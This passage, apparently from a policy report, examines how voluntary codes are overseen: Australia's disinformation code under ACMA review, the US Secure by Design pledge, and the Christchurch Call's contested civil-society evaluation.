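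The code still attracts new members. QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors climate coverage, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) describes two plenary meetings a year and several working groups, and calls the code the only way for many civil society organisations to deal directly with the large platforms. DRI also says these contacts have led platforms to make prompt policy decisions. Both groups take part in the code, so they have some reason to favour it, but an audit could not easily provide the same access.

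The Commission has begun to enforce the duties behind the code. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of its "For You" feed (Isola 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The findings rest on Articles 34 and 35, which would also apply to a platform with inadequate measures against disinformation, but this case concerns repeated recommendations of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

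## Regulator reviews: Australia's disinformation code

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's media regulator, has reviewed Australia's disinformation code five times since 2021. In its first review, it asked for legal powers over the platforms, which Parliament has never granted. The Australian government tried to give the code legal backing but gave up in November 2024, whereas the EU's disinformation code gained a place in law in 2025.

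### The code and its checks

In 2019 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission completed an inquiry into digital platforms. According to a position paper by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the commission recommended a mandatory code for complaints about disinformation and a regulator to monitor the problem. That December, the government instead asked the major platforms to write a voluntary code and assigned ACMA to oversee it.

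The companies' trade association, the Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), wrote the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) and published it in February 2021. The Star's *Global tech firms in Australia launch anti-disinformation code* (2021) lists the first signatories as Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, TikTok and Redbubble, a marketplace for artists' designs. They had reason to take the government seriously, because Parliament passed a law that same week to make Facebook and Google pay for news.

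The code covers disinformation, which people spread with intent to deceive, and misinformation, which they spread innocently. Only two of its 11 commitments are compulsory. Every signatory must take some measures to reduce the risk of harm from false content and tell the public what those measures are. A company can choose among the other nine, which include giving users a way to report false content, explaining how recommendations work, cutting off advertising revenue and supporting researchers. Adobe accepted five of the 11, Apple accepted seven, and the other large companies accepted all of them.

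Signatories report every year if they have a service with more than a million monthly users in Australia. The code doesn't make them publish their user numbers, so ACMA found it hard to tell which companies this rule covered. In 2022 DIGI hired an independent reviewer to fact-check the reports before publication, according to CommsRoom's *Voluntary misinformation code's first review launched*. ACMA later concluded that the reviewer's role didn't seem to include checking the data itself.

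A complaints committee, whose members are independent of DIGI and the signatories, decides whether a company has broken the code. It does not hear complaints about individual posts. People also cannot take a complaint to the regulator, ACMA, because it has no power to enforce the code, according to its page *Online disinformation and misinformation*.

### What ACMA found

In its first report, in June 2021, ACMA asked for powers to demand information from platforms and make them keep records. It also asked for reserve powers to register industry codes, enforce them, and set standards of its own if a code failed.

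DIGI reviewed the code in 2022. It lowered the threshold for harm from an "imminent" threat to a "credible" one and made reporting easier for small companies. Gizmodo Australia dismissed some of the other changes as rewording, but noted that signatories would have to be clearer about which of their products the code covered. The review did not examine the reporting and complaints arrangements, and ACMA called this omission a missed opportunity.

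In its second report, in July 2023, ACMA found that company reports were "not working to provide transparency" (quoted in InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'*). ACMA also wanted the code to cover large group chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. DIGI responded with new guidelines that asked companies to explain major policy changes and describe what they were doing about AI-generated falsehoods.

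For the third report, *Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), ACMA reviewed every company report since 2021 and tried to compile the numbers into trends. The table shows the removals ACMA could find for Australia, with 2024 figures from a summary of the fourth report, *Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation*.

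| Items removed in Australia | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 91,000 | 9,700 | 350 |
| YouTube | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,169 |
| TikTok | 15,702 | 28,511 | 20,954 |
| LinkedIn | 5,602 | 1,540 | 1,259 |
| Redbubble | 119 | 26 | 61 |

YouTube's figures rose tenfold in 2023 because Google had started to count spam and scams together with misinformation, a change it did not explain. The rise is therefore not evidence that YouTube became stricter. Meta's figures appear to cover only harmful health misinformation, so they fell steeply once the company relaxed its rules on COVID-19. Readers can learn little from them about how Meta treats false claims on other subjects.

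Other figures were probably wrong. Meta first reported that it had removed 180,000 items from Australian accounts in 2021, but a later report gave the same number as a worldwide total. TikTok labelled a set of 2022 figures as Australian, but ACMA thought they were most likely global. Microsoft's complaint total did not match its own breakdown.

ACMA praised Microsoft for reporting the same advertising data each year, but those data are also puzzling. Microsoft reported that it rejected advertisements in Australia 1.33 billion times in 2023 for containing or leading to disinformation, or about 50 times for every person in the country. It attributed the growth partly to its expansion into new international markets, which doesn't obviously explain a rise in an Australian figure.

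These errors came to light only because officials spent months comparing reports from different years, and they could compare only what companies had published. ACMA did not accuse anyone of hiding anything. Moonshot, a consultancy that ACMA hired to test a proposed set of common measures, concluded that outsiders could not feasibly verify the companies' data or collect their own.

The companies reported no Australian data for many of their commitments. Redbubble gave no relevant figures for nine of its 10 commitments, and TikTok gave none for six of its 11. No company had set a target, although DIGI's own reviewer had repeatedly recommended targets. The reviewer also wrote that improvement in the reporting "has stalled".

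The fourth report, in 2025, found modest progress. ACMA counted 170 datasets from the eight signatories, 117 of them specific to Australia. Only 27 of those covered three years or more, and 25 came from Microsoft. Google published the most Australian datasets, 45, but none covered three years.

ACMA (2025) also warned that support for outside fact-checking appeared to be "stalling". Brookes, in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia*, reports that Facebook and Instagram had about 3 million fewer items with a fact-checker's warning label in 2024 than in 2023. Facebook alone had 9.2 million such items in 2023.

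The regulator's public surveys provide some evidence that doesn't come from the companies. In *Majority Australians encountering misinformation online* (2025), 23 per cent of adults said they had reported their most recent encounter with misinformation to the platform. Of those who learned the outcome, 30 per cent were told the post broke no rules, down from 52 per cent a year earlier. Platforms may have agreed with users more often, or users may have reported more obvious cases. The survey also relies on respondents' own judgement of what is false.

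### The expulsion of X

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add an Indigenous advisory body, known as the Voice, to the constitution. Less than three weeks before the vote, the research and campaign group Reset.Tech Australia noticed that users of X, formerly Twitter, could no longer report political misinformation. The next day it wrote to X's managing director for the region, in *An open letter to Angus Keene* (2023), that five people around the country had looked for the reporting tool and failed to find it. X still had a policy against some kinds of misleading posts during a referendum, as the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed out, but users had no way to report posts that broke it.

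X did not answer, and Reset.Tech complained to DIGI. The case was easy to judge because X had promised a reporting tool, anyone with an account could see that it was missing, and the committee did not have to decide whether any post was false. According to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*, X agreed to attend a meeting in November, then withdrew with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health. It never submitted a defence.

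On 27 November the committee found that X had committed a serious breach and removed it as a signatory, the strongest penalty available. The decision came six weeks after the referendum. X had voluntarily left the EU disinformation code that May, but had remained a signatory to the Australian code while ignoring its procedures.

Removal from the code had few consequences for X, which paid no fine and did not have to restore the tool. X also no longer had to publish a yearly report, and UTS (2024) observed that no rules on misinformation now applied to it in Australia. By contrast, the same article reports that when X failed to answer questions from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, which has statutory powers, the commissioner fined it more than $600,000 and went to court when it did not pay.

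Expelling a member may protect the reputation of the remaining companies, but it does not help the expelled company's users. X kept its Australian users after its expulsion, but the public lost the only regular account of how X dealt with misinformation. B&T's *Disinformation Regulation Called For After X Kicked Out Of Social Self-Reg Code* reported that Reset.Tech's director, Alice Dawkins, called removal a last resort and asked for legislation.

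Five months later a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, and false claims about the killer's identity spread online. ACMA asked the platforms what they had done about the claims. X was the least cooperative. It met the regulator but had not supplied the information by September. Some other companies, including signatories to the code, answered without giving the evidence ACMA had requested on whether their measures worked.

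Reset.Tech also complained about Meta, alleging that its system of warning labels was weaker than its yearly report claimed. The committee dismissed this complaint because it found no convincing evidence of false statements in the report. InnovationAus reported that the rules required information to be "materially false" for a complaint to be upheld. Outsiders can seldom prove that about a company's internal process. By May 2024 the committee had considered only these two complaints, which ACMA thought was a low number given how worried Australians were about misinformation.

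### The bills of 2023 and 2024

The government published a draft bill in June 2023 that followed ACMA's recommendations of two years earlier. The bill would have let ACMA demand information from any large platform, whether or not it had signed the code, and make rules about what records platforms must keep. ACMA could also have registered an industry code, making it enforceable, and imposed its own standard if a code proved inadequate. The maximum fines would have been 2 per cent of global turnover for breaking a registered code and 5 per cent for breaking a standard.

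The draft defined misinformation as false, misleading or deceptive content that was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. It exempted professional news and anything a government had authorised. The Victorian Bar objected that this favoured governments over their critics. The Australian Human Rights Commission thought the draft did not protect free expression well enough, and religious groups feared that platforms might treat statements of doctrine as misinformation. The opposition Coalition called the plan censorship.

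A revised bill reached Parliament in September 2024. It kept the main powers and the fines, and added direct duties on platforms to assess their risks and publish their policies. It dropped the exemption for governments, narrowed the list of harms, and covered only content that could reasonably be verified as false. It also exempted content that people shared reasonably for religious, academic, artistic or scientific purposes. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, said the revisions carefully balanced the public interest in combating harmful falsehoods with freedom of expression, according to Public Spectrum's *Government reinforces digital platform transparency*.

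Supporters pointed out that ACMA would not have been able to order the removal of particular posts. Civil liberties campaigners replied that it would not need to, because a company facing a fine of 5 per cent of its turnover would delete doubtful posts to be safe. This was the critics' best argument, because the bill set no comparable fine for deleting too much. The bill exempted "reasonable" religious speech, but someone would still have had to decide what was reasonable.

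Reset.Tech Australia made the opposite criticism of the 2023 draft. Its submission argued that codes written by industry provide weak protection and leave out companies that choose not to sign, such as Telegram. It wanted the regulator to write the code.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in early November. The Coalition, the Greens and several independents opposed it in the Senate, for different reasons. Rowland withdrew it on 24 November because it had no prospect of passing.

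Because the bill failed, ACMA did not get the proposed powers to collect information. It had expected these powers to be the most effective part of the bill. They also raised fewer problems for free speech than a standard would have, since a platform can report how many posts it removes without removing any more. ACMA could also have used them to collect figures on wrongful removals, the harm the critics feared. A bill limited to these powers might have attracted less opposition, although some critics distrusted any role for the regulator in this area.

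### The code without a bill behind it

The threat of legislation had given companies a reason to write the code in 2021, but the pending bill later slowed work on it. The signatories postponed the review due in 2024 because they wanted to know first whether there would be a law, and ACMA accepted this as reasonable.

DIGI finally opened the review on 30 September 2025, ten months after the government withdrew the bill. According to UTS (2025), the main question was whether to remove misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation. ACMA had asked for the code to cover both when it was first written. The change would greatly reduce what companies had promised, because most people who share a false claim believe it, and a platform can rarely prove otherwise. UTS (2025) opposed the change in its submission and noted that DIGI's code was now the only Australian instrument dealing with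 the subject.

DIGI's proposal fits the bargaining model, in which companies do less once a law becomes unlikely. The fall in removals and warning labels is weaker evidence for the model because it happened during 2024, and the bill was not dropped until nearly eleven months into that year. Meta's removals had also already collapsed in 2023. Even a later decline would have more than one possible cause, because the political climate in the United States changed in January 2025.

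Few companies have left the code, which had nine signatories in September 2024, eight a year later and seven by June 2026. The two that left were Adobe and Legitimate, which makes an AI tool for journalists. Neither runs a large social network. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Apple stayed. Membership requires little of them because they choose most of their commitments and set no targets, while leaving would attract attention.

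The code has even gained some promises. Updated rules in 2026 will require platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and support the integrity of elections, according to MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026). The summary doesn't mention DIGI's proposal to drop misinformation from the code. The headline figure of millions of blocked accounts comes from DIGI's annual report and is another measure of activity.

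ACMA's fifth report followed in November 2026. Most signatories now supplied a substantial proportion of Australian data, but Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code* reported that the regulator still could not compare companies properly because it lacked standard measures. ACMA had made much the same complaint in 2023, when a bill was forthcoming.

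Parliament meanwhile passed a law on 25 November 2026 requiring platforms to act proactively against harmful content and features, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). A Senate committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), divides the new duty into protection from seriously harmful material and conduct, and protections for children. False claims that fit neither category are probably still left to the voluntary code.

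## Companies' own progress statements: the US Secure by Design pledge

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 software makers on 8 May 2024. Most of the evidence about its results comes from the companies' own blog posts. Nobody seems to have compared all the companies' progress reports, as Australia's media regulator did with the reports that platforms had published under its disinformation code.

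The pledge was part of a campaign, begun in 2023, to shift the burden of security from software users to software makers. Axios' *Big Tech companies sign CISA pledge to improve security practices* (2024) reported that Brandon Wales, CISA's executive director, argued at the launch that nobody could deal with 18,000 new vulnerabilities a year "one at a time". If a company removes the cause of a whole type of flaw, its customers no longer have to patch each instance.

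### Seven goals and one year

The pledge covers software and cloud services for organisations, though makers of other products may also sign. In the table, multi-factor authentication (MFA) means asking for a second proof of identity as well as a password.

| Goal | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A cloud service makes administrators confirm each login with a phone or security key | Whether the service requires it, but not how many customers use it |
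| Default passwords | A firewall creates its own password instead of arriving with "admin" | One product at a time, by testing it |
| Whole classes of vulnerability | Programming tools stop text that a visitor types from running as a database command | Only flaws that become public |
| Security patches | A router installs fixes automatically | Whether the feature exists, but not how many devices are up to date |
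| Disclosure policy | A company tells researchers where to report flaws and promises not to sue those who test in good faith | The published policy |
| Vulnerability records | A company files a public record of each serious flaw and names the type of error behind it | The records, but not flaws the company keeps to itself |
| Evidence of intrusion | A cloud service gives customers logs of who opened their files | Which logs customers receive |

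Signatories promise a "good-faith effort" and have one year from signing to show progress publicly. The goals set no target levels. Under the first, companies agreed to "demonstrate actions taken to measurably increase the use of multi-factor authentication", according to the pledge text that the login-management company Okta (2025) reproduced in its one-year update. A rise from 10 to 11 per cent of customers using it would arguably be enough. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that it was unclear whether signatories could pick and choose among the goals, and that CISA could do little if they did. CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

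Vulnerability records give outsiders the best chance of checking companies' progress. Most known software flaws receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a record can include a code for the type of error. Counting records would be misleading, because a company that becomes more honest about its flaws will file more records. The share of a company's records that include the error code is a better measure, because a rise in that share is clearly an improvement.

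CISA said in 2024 that it was working on tracking these records and would eventually publish results, but no company-by-company figures seem to have appeared. When CISA released a plan for improving the catalogue in September 2026, experts complained that the agency had not published baseline figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

### How many companies reported

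The pledge had 248 signatories after six months and 367 by mid-2026, but the number of progress reports grew much more slowly. Jack Cable, who helped to run the programme, told The Record at the six-month mark that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete progress (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). That was about 6 per cent of signatories, although even the first 68 still had half their year left.

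Bugcrowd, a signatory that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, complained that many companies had shared no tangible progress after six months, and warned that the pledge could become a "checkbox exercise". Bugcrowd gains when companies take the pledge seriously, because it sells services that help them meet one of the goals, but Cable's count supports its complaint.

CISA had planned two remedies. The first was a web page linking to every company's reports, so that a company with no reports would stand out. The page exists, but at one point it listed only nine companies. It left out Okta, which had already published its status on the goals that October (Okta, 2024). So a company's absence from the page doesn't prove that it reported nothing.

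CISA also wanted a civil-society organisation to judge the companies' progress independently. No such assessment seems to have followed, and no known study examines how many signatories reported by the first anniversary or on which goals. *SoK* (2024), a review of the wider research on safe and secure default settings, found few empirical studies.

### What the companies published

The results below for Amazon and Okta come from The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Those for Fortinet, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Sophos come from the companies themselves. Cloudflare's are in *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes* (Pulla, Trishna and Lilly), and Sophos's are in *Sophos’ Secure by Design 2025 Progress* (McKerchar, 2025).

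| Company | Published result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Nearly 700,000 customers enrolled in MFA for the first time in about six months from April 2024 | How many customers still had no MFA |
| Okta | 91% of customers' administrators used MFA in late 2024, against its own target of 100% | The rate before the pledge |
| Microsoft (GitHub) | Almost 50% of users who contribute code had MFA in 2025 | The rate before the pledge |
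| Fortinet | Almost 200,000 devices installed an update within days, thanks to automatic updating | The share of all its devices |
| Cloudflare | 79% fewer passwords and keys left in its code than in the previous quarter; 44% fewer potential injection flaws | The starting numbers |
| Sophos | Over 20% of logins to its management service used passkeys, a replacement for passwords, by July 2025 | Use by customer, since frequent users count more than once |

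These figures are more useful than a count of deleted posts, because a customer with MFA is harder to hack and an updated firewall no longer has the flaw that the update fixes. But the figures don't show whether fewer break-ins followed. Cloudflare's percentages are the hardest to interpret, because a 79 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 100 exposed passwords to 21 or from 10,000 to 2,100. Cloudflare also made the count with its own scanning tools, whose rules it was changing at the time.

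Sophos, a British security company, published the most informative reports because it had made specific promises of its own, some with dates. In late 2024 it said it had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals. By July 2025 it had missed its deadline for making activity logs easier to export, a delay it attributed to an acquisition. It had also promised that customers would be able to schedule firewall updates automatically by September 2025. *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026) gave August 2026 as the new date. Checking Sophos against the pledge's wording alone would not have revealed either delay, since the company said it had already met the pledge's requirements.

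The Sophos reports also show that a company can keep a promise to disclose flaws without giving customers much protection if it doesn't look hard for them. Sophos had promised to publish a record of every serious flaw it found in its own products. In 2025 it reported that the process was ready but that it had found no such flaw. A year later, after Sophos had set AI agents to search its firewall software, it had one to publish.

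Sophos also disclosed a weakness in its MFA set-up. In June 2026, while attackers were guessing passwords on its firewalls, the company realised that accounts nobody had ever used did not yet have MFA. An attacker who guessed the password of such an account could have set up the MFA and taken it over. Sophos found no sign of widespread break-ins and now sends the set-up code by email. It deserves credit for publishing the weakness, because the percentage of customers with MFA would not have revealed it.

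### Changes that were already under way

Several of the best results came from work that began before the pledge. Amazon had announced in October 2023 that it would require MFA for its most powerful accounts. In February 2024, three months before it signed, Fortinet released the update that reached almost 200,000 devices. Microsoft's report is titled "One year of success" but covers 18 months, and it describes work under a security programme the company started in November 2023, after Chinese hackers read US officials' email.

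Other signatories had little left to do. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy, and Sophos already required MFA for all users. SecurityScorecard (2024), which rates companies' security, announced when it signed that it met all seven goals. Such a company gains recognition for its existing practices, and it can honestly report a long list of achievements even if the pledge caused very few of them.

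Companies also had reasons to improve besides the pledge. CISA's page lists the move to compulsory MFA by Snowflake, a data storage company, but Snowflake made that change after hackers used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers in 2024. Companies with nothing good to publish could also stay silent, so the available reports probably come from the more diligent signatories.

The best evidence that the pledge itself made a difference comes from Okta. It found the goals straightforward to meet in most of its products but hard to meet in every one. It said that making the commitment had led it to find exceptions, which it then intended to fix. CISA also held monthly meetings where engineers from one or two companies explained their methods to about 150 others. Such meetings could spread good practice without penalties, although similar hopes for Responsible Care were disappointed.

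Researchers could run a better test of at least one goal by comparing how often signatories and similar non-signatories included the error code in their public vulnerability records before and after May 2024. The records are free and go back decades, so this would be the nearest software equivalent to the studies of factory emissions.

### Why CISA asked for so little

Cable gave several reasons for the soft design. Signatories ranged from small firms to the largest cloud providers, so a single method would not suit all of them. CISA needed ambitious goals that companies felt comfortable accepting, and it did not want to be both "the convener and the arbiter". It also decided not to remove companies that made no progress from the list, so that customers could see who had failed to follow through. Customers would need a complete record of who reported to see this, and CISA's page did not provide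 one.

Industry pressure was another reason. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA first wanted firmer commitments, but executives resisted because they thought the agency was trying to regulate software by other means. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was pleased that CISA had accepted feedback on the pledge. CISA had no general power to regulate software makers, so it had little to threaten them with. In the bargaining model, companies facing a weak threat will accept only a pledge that requires little of them.

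### After the programme's leaders left

All three leaders of the pledge had left CISA or announced their departures before the first companies' year was over. Cable left in January 2025. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, 17 days before the anniversary, and later joined a think tank, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering in October 2026.

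The political threat had also faded. In March 2025 BSA, a trade group for large software companies, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". Cable had said that in the second year CISA would make signatories eliminate some of the practices on a new government list of bad practices, but there is no sign that it did.

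About 100 more companies signed the pledge between the spring of 2025 and mid-2026. Fear of regulation can hardly explain this, since regulation had become less likely. A more plausible reason is that signing requires almost nothing of a company and may impress customers. Bright Defense sensibly advises buyers to ask signatories what changed after they joined, though it sells help with such reviews.

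CISA still promotes the ideas behind the pledge. In September 2026 it again urged software makers to eliminate recurring types of flaw, as Zorz (2026) reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. Lord and Zabierek have since moved their work further from government by founding an organization to develop it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported that November in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

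### Binding rules in the United States and Europe

The closest American law to the pledge was a purchasing rule. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to demand more secure software, and in September 2022 the White House budget office told them to obtain a signed statement that a supplier followed certain secure development practices. CISA released the standard form in March 2024, two months before the pledge. Signing the form falsely could lead to prosecution or a fraud claim, but a signatory that ignored the pledge risked embarrassment at most.

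In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stricter version of the requirement, under which suppliers would have sent CISA evidence to check. President Trump cancelled that addition in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the original requirement too, calling it burdensome, and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form. The voluntary pledge outlasted the compulsory rule, probably because publishing a list of signatories on a website imposes no costs that companies would lobby to remove.

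The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further than the pledge. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU and allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to alert authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products with secure default settings, provide security updates for a stated period and have a policy for handling reported flaws. The Act mostly excludes cloud services that are not part of a product, although the pledge covers them.

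Neither set of rules came from the pledge. The American attestation requirement was already in force when companies signed, and the European Commission had proposed the Cyber Resilience Act 20 months earlier, in September 2022. Britain had banned default passwords on consumer smart devices nine days before the launch. The pledge and these laws overlap because they draw on the same long-standing advice from security engineers. The European deadline makes the pledge harder to evaluate, since a company that improved its default settings or updates after 2024 may have been preparing to sell its products in Europe in 2027.

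## An evaluation that met resistance: the Christchurch Call

Civil society groups evaluated ten of the governments and companies that had joined the Christchurch Call, the 2019 pledge on terrorist content. Some of the ten objected to the draft reports, and the groups voted to publish only a summary. Nobody seems to have done a similar evaluation for the Secure by Design pledge.

### The attack and its livestream

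On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist shot and killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and wounded 40 more. He broadcast the first 17 minutes live on Facebook from a body camera. Bromell (2021), in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call*, writes that the video was online for nearly an hour before police alerted Facebook. It had about 4,000 views when the company removed it. A Facebook official reportedly told members of Congress that the company's software had missed the video because there was "not enough gore".

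By then the footage had spread to other sites. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, blocking 1.2 million during upload and deleting the other 300,000 after they appeared. By the end of September it had removed 4.5 million items connected with the attack. These counts don't include the copies that Facebook missed. In April a researcher found an edited version on YouTube with 773,009 views, nearly 200 times as many as the original had before Facebook removed it.

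### Twenty-five commitments

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call in Paris two months after the attack. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted it that day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*. The organisers call signatories "supporters". The United States did not join until 2021, and President Biden missed that year's summit. 1News reported in *Biden's absence from Christchurch Call summit does not make USA's recent joining* (2021) that Ardern denied the American commitment was lip service.

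InternetNZ's *Reporting back* records that the organisers of the Paris summit admitted two observers from civil society, who could listen but not take part. Civil society groups also worried that the text let each government decide what counted as terrorism, which could expose journalists and political opponents to censorship. New Zealand responded later that year by agreeing to form an advisory network of these groups.

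The text of the Christchurch Call contains 25 commitments and sets no numerical target or deadline for any of them.

| Who made the promise | Number | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 5 | Enforce existing laws against terrorist content | "Consider appropriate action", which may include regulation |
| Companies | 7 | Report regularly on the content they detect and remove | Take "immediate, effective measures" against the risks of livestreaming |
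| Both together | 13 | Develop a way to respond quickly after an attack, perhaps a "shared crisis protocol" | "Affirm our willingness to continue to work together" |

The companies' promise to publish reports is probably the most useful to outsiders, because the reports must be "measurable and supported by clear methodology". But the promise covers only the content a company removes. Companies do not have to account for their other commitments, and Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) noted that supporters had "virtually no reporting requirements". That year's report on the Call's progress included only two companies, Google and Microsoft.

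Shortly before the summit, Facebook did announce a specific change to livestreaming. It would temporarily block users from broadcasting live if they broke certain rules. Newshub's *Jacinda Ardern defends United States no-show at Christchurch Call* (2019) reported that the new rule would have stopped the gunman from livestreaming, because he had already violated Facebook's terms. While the case was before the courts, Ardern declined to say how he had violated them, so the public could not check this claim.

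### The consultation and the evaluation

About a year and a half after the launch, the governments of New Zealand and France asked supporters what they had done to keep their commitments and how effective they thought the Call was. The final report of the Christchurch Call community consultation summarised the answers. The two governments had founded the Call, and the supporters, who were assessing their own work, had reason to present themselves well.

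The advisory network began a more independent evaluation in May 2022. *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024) lists the ten supporters the network chose: the governments of Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. The network surveyed them and looked for published evidence of what they had done. *Christchurch Call Summit discusses pathways forward* (Scoop, 2022) reports that at the Call's summit that September, Anjum Rahman of the New Zealand group Inclusive Aotearoa Collective Tāhono asked for more transparency reports from governments, in a form that people could compare.

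The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, left the network on 9 November 2023 after three years as an active member. According to its statement, officials and executives more senior than those who had taken part in the evaluation objected to the finished reports. Members of the network then heard that if they published, some countries would refuse to deal with them and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority voted to "bury" the reports. The project accused other members of withholding criticism to protect their access to policymakers.

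Yet a New Zealand library catalogues a 20-page document by the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, titled *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023). The two accounts are compatible if the network withheld its reports on the ten supporters and published an overview instead. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which housed the Call's secretariat, told Crump almost exactly this, saying that a majority of the network had decided to publish "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations". The 20-page document is almost certainly that summary.

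The dates are harder to reconcile. The department said that the network shared its drafts with supporters in November 2023, but the Internet Governance Project left on 9 November, after the vote. Either the objections, the consultation and the vote all happened within nine days, or some supporters had seen the drafts earlier.

The summary was still critical. The network wrote that it had struggled to find evidence of supporters keeping their commitments "beyond declarations of intent to do so". Supporters rarely identified any of their work as a response to the Call, which made its effect hard to measure. They may still have acted, since a platform can improve its moderation without mentioning a pledge. The finding described ten supporters as a group, so readers could not tell whether, for example, Microsoft had done more than Meta or Canada more than India.

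### The secretariat's side

The secretariat confirmed warning the network that publication could undermine trust among the Call's participants. The department refused to release the supporters' objections, saying that the supporters had made them in confidence and that disclosure could harm New Zealand's international relations. A spokesperson pointed out that leaders at the November 2023 summit had endorsed work on a new evaluation process, which would draw on the network's pilot. No evaluation of individual supporters seems to have followed.

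The network had practical difficulties too. DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content*, a Cabinet paper from July 2023, explains that the network's members were volunteers in different time zones, with one part-time administrator supported by New Zealand and France. Officials found it hard to build enough trust for members to share advice when they disagreed. They also said that studying whether algorithms lead people towards violence usually requires sensitive data and raises legal and ethical problems.

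The argument for discretion is reasonable. Governments and companies have to share information quickly after an attack, and may do so less readily with people who have just criticised them in public. A supporter could also leave the Call without penalty. But the European Commission has published test results for named platforms under its hate speech code, and no company has publicly abandoned that code over them. The secretariat was also poorly placed to judge whether the reports should be published, because it was part of the New Zealand government, one of the ten supporters under evaluation.

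The Internet Governance Project is not neutral either, since it was on the losing side of the vote. But the department's answers confirm the main parts of its account, including the objections, the secretariat's concerns and the majority decision. The accounts differ mainly in whether they say the evaluation was buried or summarized.

### The crisis response protocol

The Call's most concrete result is a procedure for governments and companies to alert one another when footage of an attack starts to spread. MFAT's *Christchurch Call*, a page from New Zealand's foreign ministry, lists three linked protocols created since March 2019: the Call's own, a European one, and one from the industry's Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Participants tested the Call's protocol at a two-day workshop in Wellington in December 2019, according to Google's *YouTube's Ongoing Commitment to the Christchurch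 Call*.

*Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reports that New Zealand has used the protocol at least twice. The first was during a terrorist attack in the Auckland suburb of New Lynn. The second was during an occupation of Parliament's grounds, when an alternative media outlet tried to share a conspiracy video about the Christchurch attack. The second case is closer to the political speech that civil society groups had worried about, and shows why the rules for activating such a protocol matter.

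Axios credits the protocol with helping to remove footage of a 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York. But Ardern told Axios that companies had often not deployed the protocols "appropriately" after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and that some were moderating less content because of budget and job cuts. A company could make those cuts without clearly breaking the Call, which includes no commitment on how many moderators to employ.

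### Who came to the summits

The 2021 summit drew 34 governments, eight companies and 30 civil society organisations, according to MFAT's *Christchurch Call second anniversary*. Google and Meta sent nobody to the Paris summit of November 2023. Macron told the BBC that this showed "they don't want to play anymore".

That conclusion was probably too strong. Google was one of the two companies in the 2023 progress report, and by the following summer Meta was helping to fund the Call. Attendance shows how much attention a company's leaders give a pledge in a given month, which may have little to do with how its moderators treat terrorist content.

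OpenAI and Anthropic joined at the same summit, along with Discord and Vimeo. Leaders and companies said in a statement, reported by Axios, that terrorists would inevitably use advanced AI without safeguards. The two AI developers took on commitments that officials had written for social networks. Some commitments, such as removing content that users upload, have no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes its own replies.

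### From a government office to a foundation

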